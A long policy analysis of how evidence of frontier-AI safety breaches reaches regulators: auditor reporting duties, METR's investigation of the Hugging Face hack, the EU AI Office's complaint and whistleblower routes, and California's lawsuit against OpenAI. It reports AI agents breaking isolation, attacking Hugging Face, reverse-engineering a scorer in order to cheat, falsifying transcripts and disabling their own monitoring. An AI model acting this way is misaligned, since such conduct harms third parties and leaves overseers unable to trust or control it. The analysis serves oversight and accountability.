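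None of the four commitments mentions a report to a government. The accord is therefore at the closed end of the scale, where findings go only to the client, though they reach the board committee and not just managers. It also lets a company choose an evaluator who never gives an opinion on compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing".

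The accord could still help an investigator. A report that reaches a board committee shows that the directors knew of the problem from that date, and an attorney general with an open investigation can subpoena it. A false public claim to have these controls could also violate consumer law.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months could notice a missing safeguard before release, whereas an annual auditor would find it afterwards. But no statute requires either company to keep its promise, and the evaluators' contracts will determine whom they may tell about what they find.

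The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the government collect evidence directly rather than through an intermediary. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme for the most advanced systems, and developers would have to hand over material on request, including model weights. Developers that deployed a system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

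If Congress legislates, SB 315 allows Illinois to let developers follow the federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules require equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. Those rules don't have to require reports to Illinois, so the state's attorney general could lose a direct source of information while keeping the power to punish violations.

### How financial auditors report illegal acts

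American securities law has had a procedure for this conflict since 1995. Companies with publicly traded securities choose and pay their financial auditors, as AI developers do in Illinois, but section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out when an auditor's finding must leave the company:

1. An auditor who comes across signs of an illegal act, whether or not it seems to affect the accounts, must work out whether one probably occurred.
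2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports formally to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, neither senior management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify either a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.
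4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if it resigns.

Private parties cannot sue an auditor over what it says in a report to the SEC under section 10A, and the SEC can seek penalties from an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. The company has a reason to correct the problem, because doing so keeps the matter private. The SEC therefore receives reports only on cases in which the board did nothing.

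Very few cases get that far. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 29 reports to the SEC between the start of 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. In a separate study, it found 919 announcements by public companies between January 1997 and June 2002 that they were restating their accounts because of accounting irregularities. Many of those restatements involved mistakes or aggressive accounting rather than illegal acts, so they can't be used to count the times auditors failed to report. But the period included Enron and WorldCom, and it is hard to believe that only about 30 boards failed to deal with an illegal act their auditor had found.

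A favourable explanation is that boards correct problems because they know the next step is a report to the SEC. The numbers cannot confirm this, because outsiders cannot distinguish a violation that the board quietly corrected from one that the auditor overlooked. Auditors can also resign before they reach the formal conclusions that trigger a report. The company must disclose the resignation, but the disclosure may reveal little about the reason. The three conditions for a formal report also leave much to the auditor's judgement, and an auditor who decides that they are met will lose a client.

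Section 10A as it stands would rarely help with AI safety, even for a developer that sells shares to the public. The missing safeguard test would have to affect the accounts materially, and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is too small to do that at a large developer. A version for AI audits would need a different trigger, such as the board's failure to correct a material departure from the safety framework within a fixed number of days.

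British banking law has a more direct rule. Since 1994, auditors of banks have had to tell the regulator about certain serious matters without waiting for the board to respond. Before then, auditors could speak to the regulator without breaching confidentiality, but they did not have to. Lord Justice Bingham recommended making this a duty after his inquiry into the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which collapsed in 1991 after years of fraud. A bank cannot easily avoid having an auditor, because it needs an audit to operate.

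### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack

No law gave an auditor or evaluator access to OpenAI after the hack in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the most detailed outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation depended on an agreement that OpenAI reached on 29 July with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

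OpenAI supplied the messages its agents left for one another and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions, including their written reasoning. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. Because the transcripts were too long to read, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

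The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, and OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. The investigators were not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage the agents had done, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere, or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was, all of which an attorney general would want to know. METR said that the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside the investigation's scope.

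Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible to solve honestly. METR also estimates that agents falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but investigators cannot assume that such logs are accurate just because the developer has not altered them.

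METR's timeline may matter most to an enforcement authority. An agent gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage, which led to a security investigation and a pause in some tests. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, erasing the messages on it, and allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. METR took much of this from OpenAI's own statements, but a state's lawyers could use it to ask specific questions about what OpenAI knew when it restarted the tests.

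OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. It also withheld some context about how the unreleased model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The terms METR describes concern publication, and an attorney general who wants the missing quotations could subpoena the private report from either organisation.

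Some readers thought that OpenAI had kept too much control. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the report as posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The reader also wanted investigators to have access as broad as that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, or a law that compels such access after severe incidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved insufficient. The report would have been considerably worse without those invitations, so its quality depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

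### A state evaluator without enforcement powers

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. Because its evaluators work for the government, part of the state knows as soon as they find a dangerous capability, and no auditor has to choose between serving a client and informing an authority.

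However, the institute is not a regulator and cannot fine a developer or block a release. Britain also has no frontier AI statute that another body could use the institute's findings to enforce. The institute tests models by agreement because no law obliges developers to give it access, and they could share less if it began passing its results to prosecutors. Its results can still inform ministers and help developers repair safeguards, and foreign authorities can cite the results it publishes. The EU connects expertise to enforcement more closely, because its scientific panel can send alerts about a model to the AI Office, which has the power to act on them.

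### Whether a duty to alert would make developers hide evidence

The usual objection to requiring auditors to alert the state is that developers would show them less. METR's report offers some support for this. Its investigators write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The prospect of a lawsuit would presumably affect a developer more than the prospect of bad publicity affected these evaluators.

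The objection is stronger if the goal is to fix problems than if it is to punish them. In an invented example, developers commit 100 violations, and an auditor who reports only to the client would find 80. If 5% of those findings leak to the state, it learns of four. If a duty to alert the state makes developers so secretive that the auditor finds only 20 but reports them all, the state learns of 20, but developers hear about 60 fewer violations that they might have corrected. An evaluator who wants safer models and a prosecutor who wants cases can therefore reasonably disagree about the same rule.

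Supporters of a duty to alert reply that the law can make access compulsory, as Illinois has already done for its auditors. A developer that refuses to provide necessary materials has probably not had the audit that the Act requires, and the penalty clause in an earlier version published by the Illinois General Assembly expressly covered failing to have one. The Act's ban on misleading statements about compliance is not limited to public statements, so a developer that falsely told its auditor that a safeguard test had taken place would probably violate it.

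Even with compulsory access, an auditor can demand only records that exist and that they have some reason to look for. Staff who expect the auditor to contact the attorney general may write down less, and a vaguer framework leaves fewer departures to find. Financial auditors face the same evasions, but the law requires companies to keep accurate books, and SEC rules prohibit officers and directors from misleading an auditor. SB 315 requires developers to keep certain documents but has no general rule about what they must record.

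A reporting sequence like section 10A's would reduce a developer's incentive to hide violations from auditors, since it could keep them from the state by correcting them quickly. But the state would never learn of violations that a developer kept repeating and correcting, and a dangerous model could stay in use while the board deliberated. A law could avoid the second problem by requiring auditors to alert the state immediately when lives are at risk. Even this limited duty might lead developers to stop inviting evaluators that depend on invitations, as METR did, so legislators would first have to give those evaluators a right of access.

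## The European AI Office's three reporting routes

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can act on the evidence it receives about model providers. It runs three channels for outside reports. Which channel a person may use depends on their relationship to the provider and on what the provider did wrong.

### Who may use each route

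The general complaint tool implements Article 85 of the AI Act, under which anyone may complain about a breach. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says consumers, companies and public interest organisations can use it. The complaint must concern an AI system that the AI Office itself supervises. In the Act, a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component it runs on. According to PPC Land, the office supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT should therefore qualify, since OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. However, the European Commission tells people not to use the tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers.

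Complaints about those articles have a separate channel under Article 89(2), which only downstream providers may use. Providers must email a signed form that explains why they qualify and gives enough information to assess the alleged breach, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

The whistleblower tool accepts reports about AI models and systems from people with a professional connection to the provider. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

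| | General complaint tool | Downstream providers' channel | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it** | Any person or organisation | Companies that build an AI system on another company's model | People professionally connected to a provider |
| **What it covers** | AI systems that the AI Office supervises; not Articles 53 to 55 | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | Breaches by model providers, and by providers of systems that the AI Office supervises |
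| **Anonymous?** | No | No | Yes, if the person wishes |
| **What follows** | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit; referral to a national authority only with consent | A reference number, an examination of the complaint, and notice if it is ineligible | Confirmation within 7 working days, a decision on whether the office is competent within 14, and feedback within 3 months, or exceptionally 6 |

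Whistleblowers can follow their report and answer questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Theirs is also the only route with a timetable, since the Commission's instructions for the two complaint routes set no deadlines.

### One email in three hands

Suppose a developer releases a systemic-risk model in the EU without first doing the risk assessment that Article 55 requires. The manager in charge of the release emails a colleague that the team will start the assessment after the launch.

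The colleague, an employee in Paris, can upload the email through the whistleblower tool. If she does so on 1 March 2027, the AI Office should tell her by 1 June, or by 1 September in an exceptional case, what it has done. These deadlines apply to the office's replies, not its decision, so the model could stay on the market throughout. She cannot use the other two routes, because the general tool excludes Article 55 and she is not a downstream provider.

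Suppose the developer's sales team mistakenly forwards the same email to a Danish company that sells a scheduling assistant built on the model. The company can file a complaint under Article 89(2), attach the email and describe its product to show that it is a downstream provider. If it had only bought chatbot subscriptions for its staff, it would not qualify and could not use the channel. Its staff probably could not use the whistleblower tool either, since a customer does not work for the developer or supply it.

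Finally, if the email reaches a university researcher through a friend at the developer, the researcher cannot use any of the three routes, even though the evidence is just as good. If the developer had hired the researcher to test its models, the researcher could use the whistleblower tool, which is open to contractors.

### The gap for researchers and campaign groups

The Commission seems to have created this gap deliberately. Its instructions for the general tool list Articles 53 to 55 among the excluded subjects and direct downstream providers to their own channel. PPC Land reports that the instructions were last updated on 31 July 2026, four days after the amended AI Act took effect, so the exclusion is unlikely to be left over from the old text.

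The Act's original wording gives researchers an argument for a wider right to complain. *Article 85* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets anyone complain about an infringement of "the provisions of this Regulation", which include model providers' duties in Articles 53 to 55. But the complaint goes to a "market surveillance authority", usually a national body that checks products, and Article 88 lets only the Commission enforce those duties. A court could still decide that the Commission must accept such complaints from anyone, but until then the narrower reading determines what people can file.

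A campaign group can formally complain that a chatbot fails to tell users they are talking to a machine, but it has no form for reporting that the developer never checked whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

One possible justification for the exclusion is that downstream providers have a direct stake, because they need the model provider's documentation to build safe products. Another is that a small office could not handle complaints from everyone, but this is less convincing because the office already invites everyone to complain about chatbots. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. If so, the office needs people who can contradict those declarations, and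 the exclusion leaves some of them out.

A researcher can still write to the AI Office informally. Article 89 lets the office take the actions it needs to monitor model providers and does not limit its sources of information, so a well-documented letter could prompt an investigation. But the writer gets no reference number, and the Commission's promises to complainants about confidentiality and notice do not cover letters sent outside its channels.

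The researcher in the example would do better to persuade the friend to use the whistleblower tool. A researcher without a source inside the developer could take test results to a company that builds on the model and ask it to complain. This may be difficult, because the company would have to accuse its supplier under its own name.

A campaign group might also try to become a downstream provider by releasing a free app built on the model. The Act's definition of a provider includes those who offer a system free of charge, so this might work, but the AI Office could dismiss the app as a pretext. The group would also take on a provider's duties for the app. A university could not do the same with a tool built solely for research, because the Act does not apply to such systems.

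### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts formally raise concerns about a model by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Most work in universities, and others come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Members of the public cannot send qualified alerts, so a researcher outside the panel has to persuade the experts to send one.

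Under Article 90, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The panel does not need proof, but a broken legal duty is not one of the two grounds. The email about the skipped assessment shows that the developer broke the law, but not that the model is dangerous. The researcher would need to add evidence of an actual risk, such as tests in which the model gave working instructions for attacking power grids.

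An alert also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes regardless of how many members vote, so abstentions count against the alert. The Commission requires this majority because an alert can have serious implications for a provider, as it explained in a recital to the regulation that set up the panel, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The alert must name the provider's point of contact and set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

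The AI Office does not have to act on an alert. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission "may" use its powers to request documents, evaluate the model or ask for changes. It can also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which places extra duties on a provider that was not already subject to them.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents or information from a provider. This power suits the skipped assessment better because nobody would first have to show that the model was dangerous. One third of the panel's members, or 20 experts, must authorise the request, and the panel must show that it needs the material for its work and that the request is proportionate. The AI Office may refuse. If it agreed to demand the model's risk assessment, the developer would have to produce one, admit that it did not exist, or risk a fine for a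 misleading answer.

There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert, but it sends alerts through a secure interface, so outsiders might not hear of one. On its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, the European Commission mentions no alert, but it does mention a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping their developers' control. The meeting suggests that the experts would be interested in a researcher's evidence about such incidents. The experts' names, biographies and declarations of interest are public.

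### Protection against retaliation

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission warned that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The AI Office could offer them only confidentiality.

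The directive protects far more people than California's SB 53. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch list employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as protected. These people do not need to hold a particular role in risk management. They must have reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, and they may report to an authority without first trying an internal channel.

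Workers who reveal confidential information are not liable for breaking a contract if they reasonably believed they had to reveal it to expose the breach they were reporting. They may still be liable if they obtained the information through a crime such as hacking. If an employer punishes someone who has reported, the court presumes the punishment was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. In California, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment.

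Like section 1102.5 in California, the directive protects reports of lawbreaking rather than of danger in general. But Article 55 imposes a legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an engineer in Paris can often report a model's growing danger as a breach of that duty, while one in San Francisco may have no violation to report.

The directive works through national laws, so the penalties for retaliation and the help available vary among the 27 member states. It protects disclosures to the press in only a few circumstances, for example if an authority failed to take appropriate action in time or if the public faces imminent danger.

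The most serious limit of the AI Office's tool is that staff outside the EU may not be protected when they use it. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), they can submit reports, but their protection depends on having a contract under EU law. Most frontier developers are American, and several employ researchers in London and Zurich, which are also outside the EU.

American law is unlikely to protect someone who reports to the AI Office. SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 covers only suspected violations of American law. The federal trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends confidential test results to the AI Office could face a trade secret claim that she would not face for making the same report to California officials. If the conduct also violates SB 53, it is safer to report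 it to the California attorney general and to speak to a lawyer before contacting the AI Office.

### What the accused company can see

The AI Office treats complaints as confidential, but the accused company may still see them. PPC Land reports that, under the privacy statement for the downstream channel, the parties to a complaint get access to the file when they exercise their rights of defence. The documents they receive may contain personal data. The Commission keeps personal data from the file for ten years after closing the case.

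The developer may therefore learn that the Danish company complained, and may see its evidence. Article 89 does not protect the company if the developer then raises its prices or declines to renew the contract. A company that depends on one model will probably look for another supplier before it files, and may no longer have much reason to complain once it finds one.

The documents a whistleblower submits can reveal who they are even if they withhold their name. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission internal papers in 1973 that showed breaches of competition law, and asked it to keep his name secret. During its investigation, the Commission gave the company copies of some of the papers, and the company used them to identify him. Police arrested Adams when he returned to Switzerland at the end of 1974, and his wife killed herself while he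 was in custody. A Swiss court later convicted him of economic espionage, which is still a crime in Switzerland.

In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the damage Adams suffered. It held Adams responsible for the other half, partly because he had not warned officials that the papers could identify him. The AI Office has better procedures than the Commission had in the 1970s, including certified encryption and restricted access to reports, but as an outsider to the company it cannot tell which details would identify a whistleblower. Whistleblowers should therefore tell the office which documents only a few people received.

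### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The office can obtain most of the information that outsiders lack. Under Article 91, it can require a model provider to hand over documents and other information about its compliance. If these are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, with access that can include the source code. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a danger to the Union, particularly after a qualified alert. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* adds that the office can interview employees. The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the provider.

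For the skipped assessment, one precise request might be enough. The office could ask for the assessment, the date work on it began and the record of the decision to release the model. It could leave out the email to protect the person who supplied it and to test whether the developer answers honestly.

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, published on Mondaq, dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Mätzler represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

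One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Anyone can see from a company's website that a summary is missing, but the Act does not require providers to publish their full risk assessments, so the office is much more likely to need an informant to learn of a safety breach.

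Lawyers could disagree about whether the August requests were binding. A Mondaq article calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the August ones were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office investigates AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a false answer. However, the Commission can fine a model provider for withholding the information, so a provider could not safely ignore a request, whatever its title.

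The Commission did not name the recipients in August, but in October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the requests to the Hugging Face hack and to the intrusions into three organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, the AI Office sent the requests because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

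No public account links these requests to any of the three reporting routes. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before announcing them. The office therefore began with what the developers chose to disclose, then used its powers to request more information.

Uuk reports that by late November the Commission had asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter's signatories want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal of a model from the market.

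Staffing may limit what the office can do. The EU announced 38 additional staff for it shortly before the new powers took effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents effectively requires technical expertise and expensive institutions that governments struggle to provide. It also warns that agents make it less clear how work is divided between the AI Office and national authorities, which could delay action.

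## How an attorney general builds a case: California v. OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI, like the AI Office's first requests, began with an incident that the company had already announced. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, could describe most of the Hugging Face hack using published reports. He needed OpenAI's help to find out how many similar incidents there had been and what its managers knew about them, and he said he got very little.

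### From a joint letter to a subpoena

City & State PA (2026) reported that a coalition of 15 states wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 to demand answers. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the coalition alleged that an experimental model had broken into several computer networks, ending with Hugging Face's. A letter like this cannot force a company to answer, but if the company destroys records after a state has told it to preserve them, the judge in a later lawsuit may penalize it.

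Bonta opened a formal investigation in early September. Shopifreaks quoted him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony that the attorney general can issue before suing, without a judge's approval or proof of a violation. The subpoena must be reasonably specific, seek relevant information and concern something his office has the power to investigate. If the company does not comply, he can ask a court to order it to, and the court can punish the company if it defies the order.

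The complaint dates the subpoena to 30 September, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). That fits Attorney General Rob Bonta's announcement, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), that he opened the investigation in September and served the subpoena later that month. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives October instead. Bonta also refers to "subpoenas", so there may have been another in October.

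### The dispute over OpenAI's answers

California Attorney General Bonta sued 47 days after serving the September subpoena. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had by then supplied only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no judge has ruled on whether its answers were adequate.

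Forty-seven days is not long to produce a large set of documents, and a company may lawfully negotiate over a subpoena's scope and withhold its lawyers' confidential advice. But Bonta's main complaint is that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and a company that has already counted its incidents should be able to list them fairly quickly.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In the complaint's introduction, Bonta says OpenAI "recently admitted" this but does not say whether it did so in a subpoena answer, a letter or a meeting. The count is also a poor measure of severity, because an agent that briefly reached a harmless website might count the same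 as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

An attorney general who is unhappy with a company's answers can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that leads only to documents and testimony. A lawsuit over the underlying violations can also lead to penalties and changes in conduct. It lets the state question OpenAI's staff under oath and demand records from others, including Hugging Face and METR, the nonprofit that investigated the hack. Suing also exposes the state to risk, because OpenAI can now demand evidence from it and ask the judge to dismiss the case on the ground that the alleged facts, even if true, break no law.

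### Where the allegations come from

Bonta pleads all of his facts on "information and belief", even those that anyone can check on OpenAI's website. But most of the main allegations match something that OpenAI, an outside investigator or a victim had already made public. The table gives the most likely source of each allegation and the evidence that could test the allegation.

| Likely source | Allegation | Evidence the state could now demand |
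|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's publications** | OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for; it promised strict control of its tests; its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Messages showing when managers learned of the gaps |
| **OpenAI's answers to the state** | It lost control of agents over 80 times during testing | The date, cause and victim of each incident |
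| **Outside investigators** | About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | Unpublished transcripts and the private version of METR's report |
| **Affected organisations, with OpenAI** | Hugging Face alerted OpenAI to the attack; models took non-public data from Australian government websites | The victims' logs and their correspondence with OpenAI |
| **Current and former employees** | Rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic loss of control | Testimony from those employees |
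| **Unclear** | OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and discouraged staff from speaking up | Internal messages, staff agreements and testimony |

Bonta could allege that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework using public evidence, without a whistleblower. OpenAI had published its promise, and after the hack it admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, KPBS reports. Bonta also cites an early October OpenAI report that found agents used inside the company could disable their own monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

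It is harder to establish when OpenAI first knew something was wrong. In July the company said its security team had discovered the models' anomalous activity. Bonta writes that OpenAI now claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both could be true if the team saw the activity but did not realise that OpenAI's agents were attacking another company. Only OpenAI has the internal alerts and messages from those days that would settle the question.

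The complaint reveals least about insiders. Bonta quotes a warning from "current and former employees" in the introduction, but he doesn't name them or say whether they gave the warning to his office or published it. He has good reason to protect any informants, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state's appeals for information have worked. An insider's evidence would be most useful for the allegation that OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous tests, because the public reports mostly describe what the agents did, not what managers discussed beforehand.

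Headwaters Wire reports an allegation that the agents took about 17,600 "attacker actions" against Hugging Face. The source of that figure is also unclear. It could have come from either company's logs, and the state will have to explain what counts as an action if it wants to rely on the figure.

### Unfair competition

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business acts and practices. The state can win by proving that a practice was any one of the three. Despite its name, the law protects consumers as well as competitors.

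A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation, so California's computer-misuse statute is an obvious candidate for that other law. But the statute punishes people who knowingly access a system, and OpenAI will presumably answer that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

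California courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to consumers. Some weigh the harm it causes against its usefulness. Others require a conflict with a policy set out in a specific law, or apply a standard like the Federal Trade Commission's. If the judge weighs harm against usefulness, OpenAI can argue that it must sometimes remove a model's safeguards to test what it can do. Bonta can accept this and still object to running such tests where agents could reach the internet.

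A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on its statements and lost money. Bonta bases the claim on OpenAI's assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI may argue that these were general statements of intent, or that people choosing a chatbot don't care how OpenAI tests research models. The state's case is stronger where OpenAI promised something specific, such as the monitoring in the Preparedness Framework.

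A judge will decide this claim without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury under this law, even when the state seeks penalties.

### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so it does not depend on whether OpenAI misled anyone. Broadly, the state must prove four things:

1. OpenAI's conduct harms health, or interferes with people's use of property or enjoyment of life. Bonta says anything connected to the internet could be at risk, including hospitals and power grids.
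2. The conduct affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI can answer that the July attack harmed one company and its users, and that damage to power grids is speculation.
3. The interference is substantial and unreasonable, which means that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The relevant conduct, in Bonta's view, is unsafe testing rather than AI research in general.
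4. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of the harm. OpenAI built the test environment and switched off safeguards, so it will struggle to blame the agents alone.

California courts have applied nuisance law to business conduct before. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for lead paint in houses because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million in 2019. Knowledge was essential in that case, which may be why Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested its models "knowingly". He can use the company's own words as proof. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

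A court orders a company to abate a nuisance only if something remains to be fixed or is likely to happen again. In the lead paint case, the paint was still on the walls when the court ruled, but the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. Bonta therefore needs the other incidents more for the nuisance claim than for the penalties. He also points out that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire. OpenAI can reply that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

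### Why Bonta did not sue under SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance provision of the Civil Code. It does not cite SB 53, even though legislators wrote that law for companies like OpenAI.

The incident-reporting duty probably gave Bonta little basis for a case, since nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury in the hack. The duty to follow the safety framework looks more promising because it does not require an injury, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not do the monitoring its framework called for. However, OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows that the company will contest what the framework requires. Losing the first case under a new statute could weaken the statute, so Bonta may want OpenAI's internal documents before bringing one.

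SB 53 is also less useful to the attorney general because it offers only a fine, and he wants more than that. Its ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith, while the Unfair Competition Law can apply to a promise that was honest but misleading.

Bonta can still bring SB 53 into the case. A violation could make OpenAI's conduct "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, and he could ask to add a separate claim if the company's documents support one.

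### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says it has been open about the hack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, told affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to The Vanguard USA. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that OpenAI hid the Hugging Face incident after July, but it doesn't address Bonta's point about the other 80 or so incidents, because OpenAI chose which ones to describe in public.

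In his statement to CBS News, Pusateri also objected that California was singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the large AI developers have found. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS. In September, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well, TheWrap reported. Four days before he sued OpenAI, private groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five AI companies.

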